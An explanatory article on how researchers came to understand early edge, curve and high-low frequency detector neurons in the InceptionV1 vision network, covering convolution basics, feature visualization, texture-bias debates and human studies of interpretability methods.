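# How early edge and boundary detectors in vision networks came to be understood

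## Background: convolutional networks, edges and spatial frequency

An image-recognition network is a computer program that takes in a photograph and returns a guess at what it shows. Many of these programs are convolutional neural networks, which remain a cornerstone of computer vision alongside the newer vision transformer, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks*. A convolutional network processes a picture in a series of layers, and the units in the first few layers respond to simple local properties, such as a step from dark to light or a short curve. These detectors aren't written by hand but form during training, when an algorithm adjusts millions of numbers to improve the guesses, so anyone who wants to know what a unit does has to work it out afterwards.

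Some units in a vision network can be understood at a glance, but others take longer. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that one kind, the high-low frequency detector, confused them at first. To follow how they made sense of it, it helps to know how a convolutional network turns pixels into responses and what "frequency" means in an image.

### How a convolutional layer works

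A digital picture is a grid of numbers. A greyscale picture has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer applies a much smaller grid of numbers, called weights, to the picture. The computer lays the small grid over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. Then it slides the small grid along and repeats this until it has covered the whole picture.

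Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* gives an example small enough to check by hand. The image is a 3×3 grid of pixels with the values 0 to 8, running left to right and top to bottom. The weights form a 2×2 grid, with 0 and 1 in the top row and 2 and 3 in the bottom row. In the top left corner of the image, the weights cover the pixel values 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the sum of the products is 0×0 + 1×1 + 2×3 + 3×4 = 19. The other three positions give 25, 37 and 43.

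The layer then adds a constant, the bias, to every total and replaces every negative result with zero. Engineers call this last operation ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". A network needs ReLU or something like it because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. Without it, a stack of layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not.

The results form a new grid, or map, that shows how strongly each part of the picture matched the weights. Researchers call one such map, with the weights that produce it, a channel. In this line of work, a neuron means one channel, which computes the same function at every position in the image. A layer has many neurons, and from the second layer on, their input is the maps from the previous layer instead of the picture. Each neuron therefore has a separate small grid of weights for every neuron in the previous layer, and it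 adds up the results from all of them. Activity in the earlier neuron excites the later one (raises its response) at positions where the weight is positive and inhibits it (lowers its response) where the weight is negative.

The receptive field of a neuron is the patch of the image that can affect its response at one position. It grows with depth. If a neuron takes input from a two-by-two grid of neurons, and each of those takes input from a two-by-two grid of pixels, nine pixels can affect it.

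A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Olah and colleagues define it as a scalar function of the input, meaning a single number that the network computes from the picture. Often one neuron represents a feature, and the words "neuron" and "feature" are then almost interchangeable. Sometimes the feature corresponds to a weighted combination of several neurons.

### InceptionV1

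Most of the work on early detectors concerns one network. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, described it under the name GoogLeNet, their entry in that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Researchers now usually call it InceptionV1. It takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through 22 layers with weights. The first five stages, which researchers treat as five layers, make up what they call its early vision:

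| Layer | Neurons | Size of the weight grids | Largest receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7×7 | 7×7 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 1×1 | 11×11 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 3×3 | 19×19 |
| mixed3a | 256 | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 | 59×59 |
| mixed3b | 480 | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 | 91×91 |

That makes 1,056 neurons, few enough for a small team to look at every one. The two "mixed" layers are named for running grids of several sizes side by side. The receptive fields grow faster than the grid sizes alone would suggest, because the network also shrinks its maps. The first layer moves its grid two pixels at a time. Twice in this stretch, a step called max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, which halves the map's width and height. By mixed3b, a neuron can take input from a patch about 90 pixels across, large enough for an eye or part of an animal's outline.

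### Edges

Long before networks set their own weights, engineers designed small grids by hand to find edges. One of the best known is the Sobel filter. MIT's *Image Derivatives*, a chapter of a computer vision textbook, builds it from two pieces. The row 1, 0, −1 subtracts the brightness on the right from the brightness on the left. The column 1, 2, 1 spreads that comparison over three rows, so that one noisy pixel counts for less. Here is the result, next to two patches of a picture in which 0 stands for black and 10 for white:

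```
   weights          a step           uniform
  1   0  -1       10  10   0       10  10  10
  2   0  -2       10  10   0       10  10  10
  1   0  -1       10  10   0       10  10  10

  total:              40                0
```

On the step, the left column contributes 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 and the right column contributes nothing. On the uniform patch, the right column subtracts exactly what the left column adds. The weights sum to zero, so every uniform patch gives zero, whatever its brightness.

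A neuron with these weights is an edge detector, but it detects only certain edges. If the dark side is on the left, the total is −40, which ReLU turns into zero, so the neuron responds to only one polarity (which side of an edge has the higher value). If the edge is horizontal, with white above black, the total is also zero. To detect all edges, a network needs several such neurons with different orientations and polarities. These sets are common in early layers, and researchers call them families.

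Training can find weights of this kind without an engineer choosing them. Dive into Deep Learning demonstrates this with a grid of two weights that start as random numbers. The correct edge detector for the exercise is 1, −1, and after ten rounds of correction the weights are 1.04 and −0.93. Learning is easier in this demonstration because the program compares its output with a finished map of the edges in every round. InceptionV1 also formed edge detectors in its first layer, although its training set gave only the category of each photograph and no information about edges.

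### Gabor filters and the visual cortex

The edge detectors in a trained first layer seldom look exactly like Sobel filters. They look more like small patches of stripes that fade out towards the rim, a shape known as a Gabor filter. The recipe, as MIT's *Filter Banks* gives it, is to take a wave and multiply it by a bell-shaped window. Leaving out a constant factor, the weight at position (x, y) is

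exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) × cos(ux + vy)

The first part is the window, and σ sets its width. The second part is the wave, and u and v together set the direction and spacing of its stripes. The filter responds most strongly to image structure with the same orientation and spacing. With a sine in place of the cosine, the filter has a positive stripe on one side of its center and a negative stripe on the other, and it behaves much like a smoother Sobel filter.

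Olah and colleagues call it a widely accepted fact that networks trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in their first layer. InceptionV1 learns them too, though its filters are messier than those of later networks. Most of its other first-layer neurons respond to colour contrast.

Physiologists had found something similar in animals decades earlier. The term "receptive field" also comes from physiology. According to *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, Sherrington used it for the area of skin where a touch could set off a reflex, and Hartline extended it to the retina. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in a cat's visual cortex and getting no response to spots of light. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, quotes Hubel on what happened when they inserted another slide with a black dot: "the cell went off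 like a machine gun". The edge of the glass slide had cast a thin moving shadow, and the cell was responding to a line at that orientation, not to the dot.

Hubel and Wiesel later divided these cells into simple and complex ones. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor models* lists their criteria for a simple cell: it has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, it adds up its input roughly linearly, and the two kinds of region cancel out in diffuse light. The Sobel filter meets all three criteria because it has a positive and a negative column, computes a plain sum, and gives zero on a uniform patch. A complex cell also prefers one orientation, but its response depends much less on the edge's exact position. *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* describes a complex cell as responding to an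 edge anywhere in its receptive field, whereas a simple cell needs the edge at a fixed place.

Hubel and Wiesel proposed that complex cells get their tolerance by pooling the output of several simple cells, and a network can do the same. Reversing all the signs in the Sobel neuron above gives a second neuron. A white-to-black step produces 40 in the first neuron and 0 in the second, and a black-to-white step produces the reverse. A third neuron that adds the two responds with 40 either way, so it signals an edge regardless of polarity. MIT describes a smoother version, which squares the outputs of a sine and a cosine Gabor filter and adds them. In InceptionV1, neurons of this sort appear in the second layer, conv2d1. That layer's grids are only one position wide, so it can only combine first-layer neurons at the same position.

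### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image. In a portrait with a sharp sitter and a blurred garden behind, the sitter's knitted jumper has high spatial frequency because its brightness rises and falls many times within a centimetre. The blurred hedge has low spatial frequency because its shade of green changes gradually. Photographers call the look of such a blurred background *bokeh*. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) has examples from real photographs, including the mesh of a microphone and the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, both sharp against a soft background.

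Blur spreads the light from each point over its neighbours. This flattens the fine variation in a region but leaves its average brightness alone, so a sharp region and a smooth one can differ a great deal in frequency without differing at all in average brightness. An extreme case is a fine checkerboard of black and white next to plain grey:

```
 10   0  10   0   5   5   5   5
  0  10   0  10   5   5   5   5
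 10   0  10   0   5   5   5   5
```

The border between the two halves is easy to see, but the Sobel filter outputs zero there. When its left column lies over 10, 0, 10 and its right column over 5, 5, 5, the left side contributes 10 + 0 + 10 = 20, the right side subtracts 5 + 10 + 5 = 20, and the total is zero. The output is also zero at every other position, both along the border and inside the checkerboard, and it stays zero when the filter is rotated 90 degrees. MIT notes that the same thing happens in one dimension, where the row 1, 0, −1 gives zero on the alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1.

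A finer detector does not solve the problem by itself. The two-weight grid 1, −1 responds to the checkerboard with alternating values of 10 and −10, but it responds all over the texture, so it marks the individual squares instead of the border. Averaging its output over a wider area does not help, because the positive and negative values cancel and leave zero on both sides. Any weighted sum has this limitation, because its average response to a region depends only on the region's average brightness, which is the same for the two halves.

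ReLU makes the two regions distinguishable by setting negative values to zero. The output on the checkerboard then alternates between 10 and 0 and averages 5, while the output on the grey stays at 0. This average is a rough measure of how much fine texture a region contains, and a later layer can compare the averages on the two sides of a border. Real photographs are rarely so evenly balanced, and most object borders also have some step in brightness. Still, a network that relied on brightness edges alone would lose a useful cue, particularly in photographs where only the subject is in focus.

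### Why later weights need context

In a network's first layer, though not in later ones, it is nearly possible to read off what each neuron does from its weights. A neuron in conv2d0 has a seven-by-seven grid of weights for each of red, green and blue. Together the three grids make a tiny colour picture in which the stripes of a Gabor filter are visible. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights* that researchers often publish such pictures for the first layer but almost never look at the weights of any other.

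The weights in the other layers cannot be printed as a picture because they connect to unknown quantities instead of colours. A neuron in conv2d2 has a three-by-three grid of weights for each of the 64 neurons in conv2d1, 576 weights in all. Suppose one of those grids is the Sobel filter. It detects a brightness edge if the earlier neuron measures brightness, but a border between textured and smooth areas if the earlier neuron measures fine texture. Applied to the crude texture measure from the checkerboard, which is 5 on one side and 0 on the other, the Sobel filter gives 20 at the border it missed before.

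Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe first-layer weights as "contextualized automatically", whereas researchers must understand the neurons before they can interpret the weights in any other layer. Voss and colleagues compare this task to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the machine instructions. An engineer can learn little from an instruction to add one register to another until they have worked out what the registers hold and named them. Once researchers have named the neurons in the same way, they can study a circuit, which is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

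The neurons' names must come from a source other than the weights under study, usually the images that excite each neuron, and they can be wrong. If a neuron in conv2d2 has the wrong label, every interpretation of a mixed3a neuron that relies on that label contains the same mistake.

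## What was puzzling, and what the record shows

The high-low frequency detectors of InceptionV1 are fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side of their receptive field and smoothness on the other. The story that these neurons puzzled their discoverers and then turned out to be simple is based on four statements from 2020 and 2021, and Chris Olah, who led the research, contributed to all of them.

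### The discoverers' statements

The earliest account dates from March 2020, when Olah and colleagues wrote that these neurons had confused them at first but "in retrospect, they are simple and elegant". They offered this as an example of their wider experience that many neurons look mysterious and match nobody's guesses about what a network should contain, but usually have a simple explanation.

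At a computer vision conference the same year, Olah showed a slide about neurons that are "mysterious at first but turn out to be meaningful". Its only labels are "Low Frequency" and "High Frequency". The full study, *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, followed in January 2021. Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and their co-authors write that they would not have expected such a feature a priori, though by the end they wonder whether it is so unnatural after all. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said the detectors make sense in retrospect but are "not something that I ever heard anyone predict in advance".

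These statements mix surprise at finding the neurons with confusion about what they do. A researcher can be surprised to find a neuron and still see at once what it does. The researchers mention only surprise in the 2021 article and the interview, so the evidence for confusion is limited to one sentence in the 2020 essay and one slide. They don't say in any of the four sources what they first took the neurons for, how long the confusion lasted or what ended it.

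Critics could object that researchers would only ever understand the neurons they had already thought of. A neuron that is baffling at first and turns out to be simple is a good answer to that objection. Schubert and his co-authors use the story this way, and so does Olah in the interview. All the testimony about the confusion therefore comes from one small group with a case to argue, though that is no reason to think they made it up. The claim that the neurons are simple depends less on their word, because anyone with a copy of the network can test it.

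### Traces from before 2020

*Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Alex Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, explained how to produce an image that makes a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. Its companion page, *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, shows these images for the neurons in mixed3a and every later layer. Pictures of the high-low frequency detectors were therefore public more than two years before anyone published a name for them.

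The captions don't single out these detectors. The mixed3a caption mentions "some quite interesting textures", and the mixed3b caption says that the textures become more complex but stay very local. The authors advise readers to start exploring several layers later, where wheels and dogs on leashes appear. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the announcement of the article, describes a network that builds textures from edges, patterns from textures and parts of objects from patterns. A neuron that compares two textures doesn't clearly fit into that sequence.

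The appendix shows that Olah and Schubert had the pictures in 2017 and described them only as textures. The captions aren't evidence of confusion, because they don't mention curve detectors either, and the same group later said it had understood the basics of those at first glance.

The method used to make the pictures may help to explain why. Most images in the 2017 article maximise a neuron's response at every position at once, which gives a repeating pattern in an early layer. This works well for a neuron that responds to a uniform texture, but badly for a high-low frequency detector, because the area that has to be smooth for one position has to be textured for the next. The resulting compromise makes a border hard to tell from a pattern.

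Researchers at the time were also suspicious of fine texture. Without constraints, the method produced images full of "nonsensical high-frequency patterns", and much of the article is about ways of suppressing them. The discoverers could easily have mistaken fine texture in half of a patch for leftover noise. Both explanations are inferences from the method, since the discoverers never said what had misled them.

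The discoverers must have worked out what the high-low frequency detectors do by March 2020, and probably after November 2017, but no document from between those dates records the confusion as it happened. Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018. He was the first to note the detectors as something to study, and Schubert carried out the detailed analysis, but the published credits don't date either step. In October 2019 Olah gave a keynote at a workshop on visualization and AI. He and his colleagues later described the talk as an earlier presentation of the ideas in their 2020 essay. Its abstract, in the programme of IEEE VIS (2019), the conference that hosted the workshop, mentions "a rich world of interacting features" but doesn't name any kind of neuron.

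### Curve detectors and boundary detectors

Two other kinds of neuron from the same layers often come up alongside high-low frequency detectors, and their histories are different.

Curve detectors were never very puzzling, because physiologists had already found cells in the monkey visual cortex that respond to curves, and people could easily imagine how a network might assemble a curve from short edges. The researchers who studied the curve detectors in mixed3b were surprised by how much there was to find out. They expected to spend a week and spent months, but the work refined their first impression and didn't overturn it.

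Object boundary detectors combine edges with colour contrast, changes in frequency and other cues, but their feature visualizations and dataset examples make them look like ordinary edge or curve detectors. When the InceptionV1 researchers described these neurons in 2020, they warned readers against taking them for plain edge detectors, but did not say that they had made the mistake themselves.

"Edge detector" is a loose name for both high-low frequency detectors and object boundary detectors, and it leaves out what is interesting about each. A high-low frequency detector can respond where there is no step in brightness or colour, such as at the border between the checkerboard and plain grey. The discoverers also used the word "edge" loosely. The web address of their 2021 article ends in "frequency edges".

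A high-low frequency detector is not a boundary detector either. One of them responds to the border between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen, which are parts of one object, and to the lettering of a watermark. An object boundary detector takes some of its strongest input from edge detectors, so "edge detector" is an incomplete name for it. Applied to a high-low frequency detector, the name describes the wrong property.

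### Why others doubted that neurons had meanings

When the discoverers were writing in 2020, many researchers took it for granted that neurons could represent recognisable things, but others thought earlier reports of such neurons were mistaken. Olah's slides give the example of a neuron in a later layer that responds to photographs of dogs' heads but might be detecting only snouts, or a kind of fur that grows only on heads. Olah and his colleagues complained that people lacked clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that happens to correlate with an object.

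The best-known reason for doubt came from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They tested people and networks on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another. For a picture of a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, a standard network called ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a score of 63.9 per cent, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan. If networks recognise objects by their surfaces, a neuron that seems to detect a dog's head may well be detecting fur. The result casts much less doubt on high-low frequency detectors, which measure texture to begin with.

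It also concerns a network's final answers, not everything it computes along the way. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) drew this distinction and measured separately how much shape information a network holds and how much of it the network uses in its decisions.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged the finding itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They pointed out that the hybrid pictures had elephant skin across the background as well as on the cat, which gave texture an advantage. In their own test, they removed one cue at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28 per cent when they destroyed local shape by cutting each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces.

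The researchers measured both treatments on 800 photographs and found that smoothing of this kind left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The test is good evidence that the network needs local shape, but because shuffling was the more severe treatment, the gap between 80 and 28 makes the network seem to need texture less than it does.

An adversarial example is a picture with changes too slight for people to notice, but which make a network give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these pictures exploit real patterns in the data, whereas the usual view was that they exploit faults in the network. The patterns, which they called non-robust features, predict the right category but are brittle and "incomprehensible to humans".

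To test whether networks use patterns that people can't see, researchers altered pictures until a network gave a chosen wrong answer, then labeled each picture with that answer. A photograph labeled "cat" might still look like a dog to any person. A new network trained on these pictures still learned to classify ordinary photographs, which only the invisible changes could have taught it. Researchers who name a network's neurons after visible things may therefore be missing much of what it does.

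Two later papers narrowed this claim. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argued that non-robust features rely on the same patterns as robust ones and may be easier to interpret than they look. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguished adversarial examples that use non-robust features from those that exploit blind spots in one network, much as the older view held. Neither paper rules out patterns that people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) lists distinguishable edges among the robust features, which people can perceive.

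In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether neurons that seemed to have clear meanings were important to a network's performance. They used ablation, which means switching off part of a network and measuring how much worse the network performs. They compared this damage with each neuron's class selectivity, or how much more strongly it responds to one category of picture than to the rest. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less, the opposite of what one might expect. Nearly all of this effect came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

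For early detectors, though, class selectivity is the wrong test. A high-low frequency detector responds to both a hummingbird's head and the mesh of a microphone, so it scores as unselective even when its function is clear. If the most useful early neurons serve many categories, selectivity and usefulness should be negatively correlated in the early layers.

Orientation preference is a better test, because edge, curve and high-low frequency detectors all have it. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a 2018 study by Ukita, who found that removing neurons with a strong preference for one orientation hurt accuracy more than removing neurons with a weak one. The review cautions that ablation can show whether a trained network uses a neuron but not whether the network needed to learn it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), a direct reply to Morcos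 and his co-authors, reported that some single neurons matter a great deal for particular categories, more than random mixtures of neurons do, although the difference for overall accuracy is small.

Olah and his colleagues noted that many of the sceptical papers were more careful than their reputation suggested. Media articles had reduced them to the claim that networks see only texture, and the team often heard this belief from people they talked to.

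### When a program names the neurons

Some researchers hoped to settle such disputes by taking human judgement out of naming neurons. Bau, Zhou and colleagues did this in *Network Dissection* (2017). They started with a fixed list of visual concepts and a collection of pictures, called Broden, in which people had marked where each concept appears. A program then compared the places where a neuron responds with these marked areas and named the neuron after the concept that matched best. MIT CSAIL, which hosts the project, gives the example of a neuron in a scene-recognition network that matched "stairways".

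The InceptionV1 researchers compared labels of this kind with their own reading of mixed3b and found many that looked wrong. Neurons whose dataset examples suggested that they detected curves, boundaries or eyes had labels for other things, often whole objects that a network is unlikely to recognise so early. The program matched neuron 372 most closely with "cat", but to the researchers it appeared to detect whiskers pointing left.

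Both labels could come from the same responses, since most pictures of whiskers are pictures of cats. A program that has to choose from a list will pick the label that correlates best, even when the correlation is weak, so it may pick "cat" if the list has no entry for left-pointing whiskers. But "whiskers" is also only the researchers' judgement from looking at pictures, and they reported no experiment to decide between the two labels.

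The episode is relevant to high-low frequency detectors because a fixed list contains only what somebody thought to include. In the 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah criticised the habit of guessing what a network contains and then looking for it. By his account, nobody had guessed that a network would contain high-low frequency detectors, so there would have been no label for them in that kind of search.

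## Evidence from behaviour: which images excite high-low frequency detectors

Researchers can find out what a neuron does by looking at what excites it, even if they have no list of candidate names. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and his co-authors studied the fifteen detectors in mixed3a using three kinds of image: pictures an algorithm built to excite a neuron, photographs that happen to excite it, and drawings designed to test their idea of what it detects. Critics have mostly attacked the algorithm's pictures, so it matters how much of the case depends on them.

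### Pictures built by optimisation

A feature visualization starts as random noise. The computer runs this picture through the network and records how strongly the chosen neuron responds. For every number in the picture, it then calculates how much a slight increase would raise or lower the response. These values are the derivatives of the response, and a picture for InceptionV1 has 150,528 of them, one for each of three colours at each of 224 by 224 pixels. The computer changes every number a little in the direction that raises the response and repeats the procedure with the new picture.

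The Sobel filter is small enough to show what comes out. Its total is a plain weighted sum, so the derivative for each pixel is the weight that lies over it. Pixels under positive weights get brighter until they reach the maximum of 10, and pixels under negative weights get darker until they reach 0:

```
   weights         noise        optimised
  1   0  -1       5   4   6     10   4   0
  2   0  -2       6   5   4     10   5   0
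  1   0  -1       4   6   5     10   6   0

  total:              2             40
```

The result is a step from white to black, which is what this filter detects. The middle column keeps its noise because its weights are zero. For a deeper neuron, the derivatives change as the picture changes, so the computer has to recalculate them at every step.

Schubert and his co-authors argue that this procedure changes pixels in the starting noise only to make the neuron respond more, so the final picture shows what causes the response. A photograph can't show this by itself, because it also contains things that merely accompany the cause.

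The argument needs a qualification, because some of what appears in a finished picture, or is missing from it, is due to constraints that researchers put on the optimisation. Without them, the optimisation fills the picture with meaningless fine patterns, which *Feature Visualization* traces partly to the layers that reduce the size of the feature maps. One remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these small changes can build up. Another is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also discourages genuine fine detail such as edges.

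This is a particular worry for high-low frequency detectors, since half of what they detect is fine texture. A weak remedy could leave texture that the neuron doesn't need, and a strong one could remove texture that it does. But either fault should affect the whole picture. The published pictures are textured on one side and smooth on the other, and the side with the texture differs from neuron to neuron. An artefact that has nothing to do with the neuron would be unlikely to produce that. (The texture is also always green and magenta, which probably has to do with the neurons' incoming weights.)

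A single picture may show only one of several things that excite a neuron. To look for others, researchers optimise several pictures at once and add a diversity term to the score, which rewards the pictures for differing from each other. In the version from 2017, the computer first records which features occur together in each picture. For every pair of neurons *i* and *j* in a layer, it multiplies their responses *a* at each position and adds up the products:

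G(i, j) = Σ aᵢ(x, y) × aⱼ(x, y), summed over all positions (x, y)

A table of numbers called a Gram matrix describes each picture's mix of textures. For every pair of pictures, the computer calculates the cosine similarity of their tables, which is 1 when the numbers in both have the same proportions. It then subtracts these similarities from the score.

The diversity term can correct a mistaken interpretation of a neuron. The ordinary visualization of neuron 143 in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added the diversity term, some of the pictures had no eyes, and they concluded that the neuron mostly responds to the texture of fur. The photographs that excited the neuron broadly supported this conclusion, and included one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

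The diverse pictures for neuron 136 in mixed3a, a high-low frequency detector, all kept the contrast between a textured side and a smooth side. Other patterns also appeared along the border, but Schubert and his co-authors think these lie outside the area that actually influences the neuron. They were "reasonably confident" that any other pattern that excited the detectors would have left some sign in the pictures.

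The method doesn't quite justify that confidence. The Gram matrix adds up responses over all positions, so it contains almost no information about layout. A picture with texture on the left has nearly the same Gram matrix as one with the same texture on the right, so the optimisation gains little by trying the second. The diversity term is therefore a poor test of whether a neuron also responds when the two sides are swapped. It can also introduce things the neuron doesn't need, such as stray eyes. And since every picture in the batch is still optimised for the strongest possible response, a pattern that excites the neuron only moderately may never appear.

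### Photographs

For the second test, the researchers ran photographs from ImageNet's training set through the network and selected those that excited a neuron most. They cropped each photograph around the position where the response was strongest, because a neuron in mixed3a takes input from a patch at most 59 pixels wide, and the whole photograph would not show which part had caused the response.

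The published crops for neuron 136 often show a textured object in focus against a blurred background. Besides the microphone and the hummingbird, they include the rubber dots on the pointing stick of a ThinkPad laptop. If all the crops were like this, "object boundary" would describe them as well as "change in frequency", because the frequency changes at the object's boundary.

The crops of the MP3 player and the watermark excite the neuron even though neither contains a border between two objects. Schubert and his co-authors therefore don't count neurons of this kind as boundary detectors, although the neurons often respond at boundaries.

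The detectors also respond to the drawings in the third test, which contain no objects of any kind. The screens and letters among the crops for one neuron would be weak evidence on their own, because they are only two kinds of exception and a sceptic could argue that both have boundaries too.

The crops can't show whether the neuron stays inactive at an object boundary without a change in frequency, because a search for the strongest responses finds only images that excite the neuron. To test this, someone would have to find photographs of one sharp, textured object in front of another and check whether the response is weak. According to the 2017 article, one advantage of photographs is that researchers can inspect the whole range of responses from weak to strong, but the crops for neuron 136 come only from the top of the range.

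Several properties also vary together in photographs. Blur reduces the variation in a region, so the sharp side of a border usually has stronger local contrast than the blurred side, as well as finer detail. The two sides often differ in colour and brightness too. A neuron that compared the contrast on the two sides, regardless of scale, would respond to many of the same photographs.

### Drawings

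In the third test, Schubert and his co-authors drew their own images, with a fine pattern on one half and a coarse pattern on the other. Because both halves were patterned, a neuron couldn't respond just to the difference between a patterned side and a blank one. The researchers rotated each drawing in steps. They also varied the ratio between the two frequencies, partly because they didn't know how large the difference had to be and partly to check that the effect of orientation didn't depend on one choice of pattern. Then they plotted every neuron's response to each combination of orientation and frequency ratio.

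Physiologists use plots of this kind, called tuning curves, to describe cells in the visual cortex. Each detector clearly responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations. The ranges differ from neuron to neuron and together cover the full 360 degrees.

The full circle matters because half a turn of a high-low border moves the texture to the other side. A thin line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors need to cover only 180 degrees. A neuron that responds to high-low borders only within a limited part of the circle is therefore selective for polarity as well as angle. It might respond to texture on the left but not on the right, for example. Rotating the border shows whether a neuron also responds when the sides are reversed, which the diversity term was badly suited to show.

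These drawings varied two properties, and they show that a contrast in frequency is enough to excite the neurons, even without fur, metal or any other real surface. The neurons might also respond to a second kind of stimulus, but the drawings can't reveal one that the researchers never drew.

### What people learn from the optimised pictures

Researchers interpret feature visualizations by eye, so one way to test the method is to measure how much people learn from them. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this for InceptionV1, using the visualization method from the 2017 article. For each neuron, a participant saw nine reference images that excited it strongly and nine that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it strongly. The references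 were optimised pictures in some trials and photographs in others, and a third set of trials had no references.

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 neurons under each condition. They chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with optimised pictures as references and in 92 per cent with photographs, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without references, they did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

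A second experiment, with 23 people, produced the same ranking and no significant difference between experts and laypeople. With only one reference image, participants scored 64 per cent using optimised pictures and 73 per cent using photographs.

Photographs have an advantage in this test because the images to choose between are also photographs. Borowski and her colleagues accept this but answer that such methods are meant to explain how neurons respond to natural images. Their answer seems fair, because supporters of optimised pictures claim that these pictures isolate the cause of a response, and someone who knows the cause should be able to recognise it in a photograph.

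The scores for mixed3a, the layer with the high-low frequency detectors, were slightly lower than for most other layers. One neuron there seems to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. The researchers found this surprisingly clear from the photographs but surprisingly unclear from the optimised pictures. Seven of the ten participants still chose correctly with the optimised pictures, compared with eight with the photographs. The researchers suspect that the diversity term was partly responsible, along with settings they had not adjusted for each layer.

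The two experiments don't measure how well people understand high-low frequency detectors. Their main trials covered seventeen neurons from mixed3a. The four high-low frequency detectors that Schubert and his co-authors identify by number (70, 110, 112 and 136) are not among them, though some of the other eleven detectors may be. The optimised pictures in the experiments also maximised a neuron's average response over the whole image, which makes the border that excites a high-low frequency detector hard to recognise, as in the pictures from 2017.

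Later work casts doubt on the absolute scores. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, ran the same kind of test on two other networks, but replaced the exciting reference photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, around number 25,000 out of 50,000. These contain almost no information about what excites the neuron. Participants still did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, choosing correctly in 60.0 per cent of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could still use the least exciting references to rule out one of the two photographs.

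This shortcut probably raised the scores in the earlier experiments too, where three participants said the unexciting images had been important to their decisions. But it can't explain why photographs did better, because in the second experiment they also did better on trials with no unexciting references.

People can choose between two photographs without knowing which part of a photograph excites the neuron. If optimised pictures isolate causes, they should help most with identifying that part. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that excited a neuron in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square patch of uniform colour over a different place. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the neuron more.

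The researchers recruited 323 people online. Those who saw optimised pictures first were right in 67 per cent of trials, compared with 66 to 67 per cent for those who saw photographs or other kinds of reference image and 60 per cent for those who saw no references. Always choosing the copy in which the patch hides less of the main object would score 63 per cent without any information about the neuron. The two researchers who had designed the test did at most six points better than the other participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

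So optimised pictures helped people somewhat but gave them no special insight into causes, at least for this kind of change. But the test would work poorly for high-low frequency detectors. The patch was 90 pixels wide, larger than the receptive field of any neuron in mixed3a, so the test can't show whether people know what belongs on each side of the border. A uniform patch inside a textured area also creates new borders between texture and smoothness, which could excite the detector instead of silencing it.

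### What the strongest response can show

From the image that excites a neuron most, even a perfect observer could learn only a limited amount about how the neuron responds to other images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) worked out how much such an image guarantees about those responses.

If a neuron's response can be anything from 0 to 10, someone who knows nothing else about it can always guess 5 and never be wrong by more than 5. Geirhos and his colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the most and least exciting images and the response to each doesn't allow a better guarantee. For any prediction method, there is a possible network with the same two extremes on which the method does no better than always guessing 5. Even correctly predicting whether the response to a new image will be closer to the top or the bottom of the range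 can't be guaranteed. Such guarantees are possible for much simpler functions, such as a straight-line function of a single number.

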